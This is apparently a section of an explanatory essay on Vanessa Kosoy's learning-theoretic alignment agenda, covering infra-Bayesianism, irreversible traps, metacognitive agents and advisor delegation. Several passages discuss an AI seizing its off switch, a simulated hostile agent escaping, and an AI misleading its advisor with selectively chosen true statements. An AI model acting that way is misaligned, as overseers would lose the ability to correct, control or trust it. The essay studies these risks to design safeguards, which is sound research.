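### When the truth is outside the class

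Even without traps, a regret bound usually assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true environment. This assumption, called *realizability*, is implausible for an AI in the real world. The AI has to plan using its hypotheses, so they usually have to be simple enough for it to simulate, but the world contains the AI itself and much else. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob does the same to Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. AIXI has this problem too, because all its hypotheses are computable and a world that contains another AIXI is not.

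In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described *infra-Bayesianism* as a mathematical framework for dealing with this problem, *nonrealizability*. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* likewise presents it as a way to model agents that can't consider the true environment possible at the outset. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set Φ of environments, closed under mixing, instead of a single one. The agent judges a policy by its worst result in the set. A class of such hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies π_γ satisfies

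$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\Big(\max_\pi\min_{\mu\in\Phi}V_\mu^\pi-\min_{\mu\in\Phi}V_\mu^{\pi_\gamma}\Big)=0$$

for every Φ in the class, where V is normalised expected reward.

Suppose half of the news site's visitors use phones. One hypothesis could be that phone users click headline A 60% of the time and headline B 40%, with no assumption about how other visitors behave. Headline A then guarantees 0.3 clicks per visitor and B guarantees 0.2. The hypothesis can be true even if the other visitors follow rules too complicated for the site to simulate. A second hypothesis could swap the two rates, and the site could learn from its phone users which guarantee it can rely on.

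Traps remain as difficult as before. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set containing a single environment, so A-good and B-good are still valid hypotheses and the original proof applies to them. The site could instead put both environments, and all mixtures of them, into one hypothesis. Tossing a coin then guarantees an expected reward of 1/2, which is the best guarantee available, so the site has no regret. But in either original environment, it still ends up in hell with probability 1/2.

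*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that neither theory has a good model of what an agent should do when there may be traps, and calls this a big open question. Kosoy has suggested that something like the absence of traps is enough to make infra-Bayesian hypotheses learnable. For example, with finitely many hypotheses and a complete reset after each episode, the agent can treat each hypothesis as a bandit arm.

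### Results since 2024

The programme's recent regret bounds mostly extend the theory in this direction. Kosoy's paper on linear infra-Bayesian bandits keeps the bandit assumption that earlier choices don't change what later choices can guarantee. She lists extending the work to full reinforcement learning as further work.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) covers a wider range of decisions. Its hypotheses assign each decision a set of possible probability distributions over outcomes. That set depends only on the current decision, so a bad decision can't permanently lower what later ones guarantee. Kosoy describes the theory that this paper generalises as a nearly universal account of regret bounds for learning in episodes, where the learner starts afresh each time.

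*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) targets worst-case robustness rather than low regret. An agent can be as robust as possible in the worst case and still have linear regret, as the coin-tossing site does in A-good and B-good. The 2025 and 2026 bounds of Plaut and colleagues allow traps, but they come from outside the programme and require an advisor.

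### Learning by running programs

A *metacognitive agent* can run programs and observe their output, so it can learn about computations as well as about its environment. Kosoy hopes that such an agent could use what it learns about computations to approximate Bayes-optimal planning, which is NP-hard in general when there are traps. An engineer does something similar by simulating a bridge before building it.

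She originally called this "Turing RL", but dropped the name because "RL" suggests a learnable environment, whereas the outside world may contain traps. The agent can explore computations freely only if running most programs does no irreversible harm. If that holds and the agent survives long enough, it can learn most facts about computations.

This brings back the assumption that mistakes can be undone, but only inside the computer, where it is more plausible. Even if most programs are harmless, an agent that runs many of them may still do irreversible harm. If one program in a million is harmful in this way and the agent runs a million at random, it has a 63% chance of running at least one. Kosoy gives the example of code that exploits a hardware flaw. An agent certain that computation has no side effects might also simulate a hostile agent that then escapes. She suggests slightly randomising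 each program's code to make any particular exploit less likely to run.

Running the AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, could in principle block such side effects. But computing on encrypted data is very slow, and Kosoy worries that an AI built this way would lose out to faster, unaligned ones.

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an AI able to invent new concepts has to search for useful thoughts in a goal-directed way, and that this search could lead it to seize control of its own off switch. If he is right, the harmful computation would be part of the AI's ordinary learning, so randomising the occasional risky program wouldn't remove it.

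Computation also can't supply missing facts about the world. A-good and B-good remain equally consistent with the site's observations, however many programs it runs before it opens. Kosoy regards the framework as increasingly important, but its detailed analysis was still pending when she reviewed the agenda's progress.

### Other agents' memory

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* presents the multi-agent case as a dilemma. If nobody can erase other agents' memories, the environment is irreversible by design, and if somebody can, conventional learning theory fails in other ways.

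The repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before, illustrates the first difficulty. Suppose the opponent either always cooperates or is a *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the learner defects once and then defects forever. The two opponents behave identically as long as the learner cooperates. Now suppose the learner first defects in round t and keeps defecting. Against the opponent that always cooperates, its regret is 0.4(t−1), because it earned 0.6 instead of 1 in each earlier round. Against the grim trigger, its regret is 0.4(T−t), because it earns 0.2 instead of 0.6 in each later round. The two regrets add up to 0.4(T−1), so over 1,000 rounds at least one of them is 199.8 or more.

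Similarly, an AI that works with people can't find out by experiment whether a user would forgive a deception, since she may remember it for the rest of their dealings.

Infra-Bayesianism helps with one part of the multi-agent problem, two-player zero-sum games, because each agent can plan for the worst its opponent might do. With suitable hypotheses, two such agents converge to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. Kosoy also proposes studying large populations in which players almost never meet the same opponent twice. Grudges would then do little damage unless reputations spread. This model doesn't fit a user and her AI assistant, however, because they interact every day.

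### Who can advise a more capable AI

With a suitable advisor, Kosoy's delegation theorem would solve the clinic's problem, because it treats corruption as another trap that the advisor always avoids.

Taylor asked why anyone should expect such an advisor to exist. People may act sensibly when left alone, but an AI can put them in situations they don't understand. If it half builds a nuclear reactor and then hands the controls to an advisor who knows nothing about reactors, the advisor's next choice is weak evidence of what is safe. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem. Even an AI that imitated the advisor's actions perfectly would hide the reasoning behind them, so the advisor couldn't take over halfway through.

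Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary of her own reasoning, so that an AI imitating the advisor would have to keep one too. The advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the AI wouldn't either. Taylor thought this was essentially the same as requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy agreed, but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the learning method itself rather than from a separate technique. The idea assumes that writing in the diary has no side effects on the world, and she had not yet turned it into a theorem.

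Delegation also requires an advisor who can take over at any moment, which is unrealistic for an AI that acts many times a second. Letting the advisor choose several steps at once creates a different problem, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With four actions, there are more than a million ten-step sequences.

The AI might also manipulate its advisor. The theorem rules this out if the advisor would never take manipulative actions herself, since the AI takes only actions she might take. Kosoy would apply the same principle to self-modification. The AI would propose a change and explain it, and the advisor would decide. To keep the explanation honest, the AI would choose only from explanations she might have written herself.

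This protects against messages no honest person would send. It may not protect against an AI that chooses among ordinary messages for their effect. For example, the AI could send the advisor ten true statements that are each typical of her but together mislead her. To address gradual corruption, Kosoy proposes limiting how far the AI's whole course of behaviour may depart from the advisor's. If the advisor would lose value only slowly on her own, an AI that stays close enough to her behaviour will too. But a tight limit also keeps the AI from doing much that she couldn't do.

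The delegation model also assumes that an action has the same effects whoever takes it. Kosoy points out that this can't be quite true, because the advisor at least remembers which actions she took. Kosoy suggests using incomplete hypotheses that leave such effects unspecified.

Some decisions have consequences too distant or too dangerous to test. Kosoy argues that the AI must then rely on what it has learned from the advisor, which amounts to human judgment. If the clinic's staff know no more about the two updates than the AI does, the AI still has a 50% chance of corrupting the channel after asking them.
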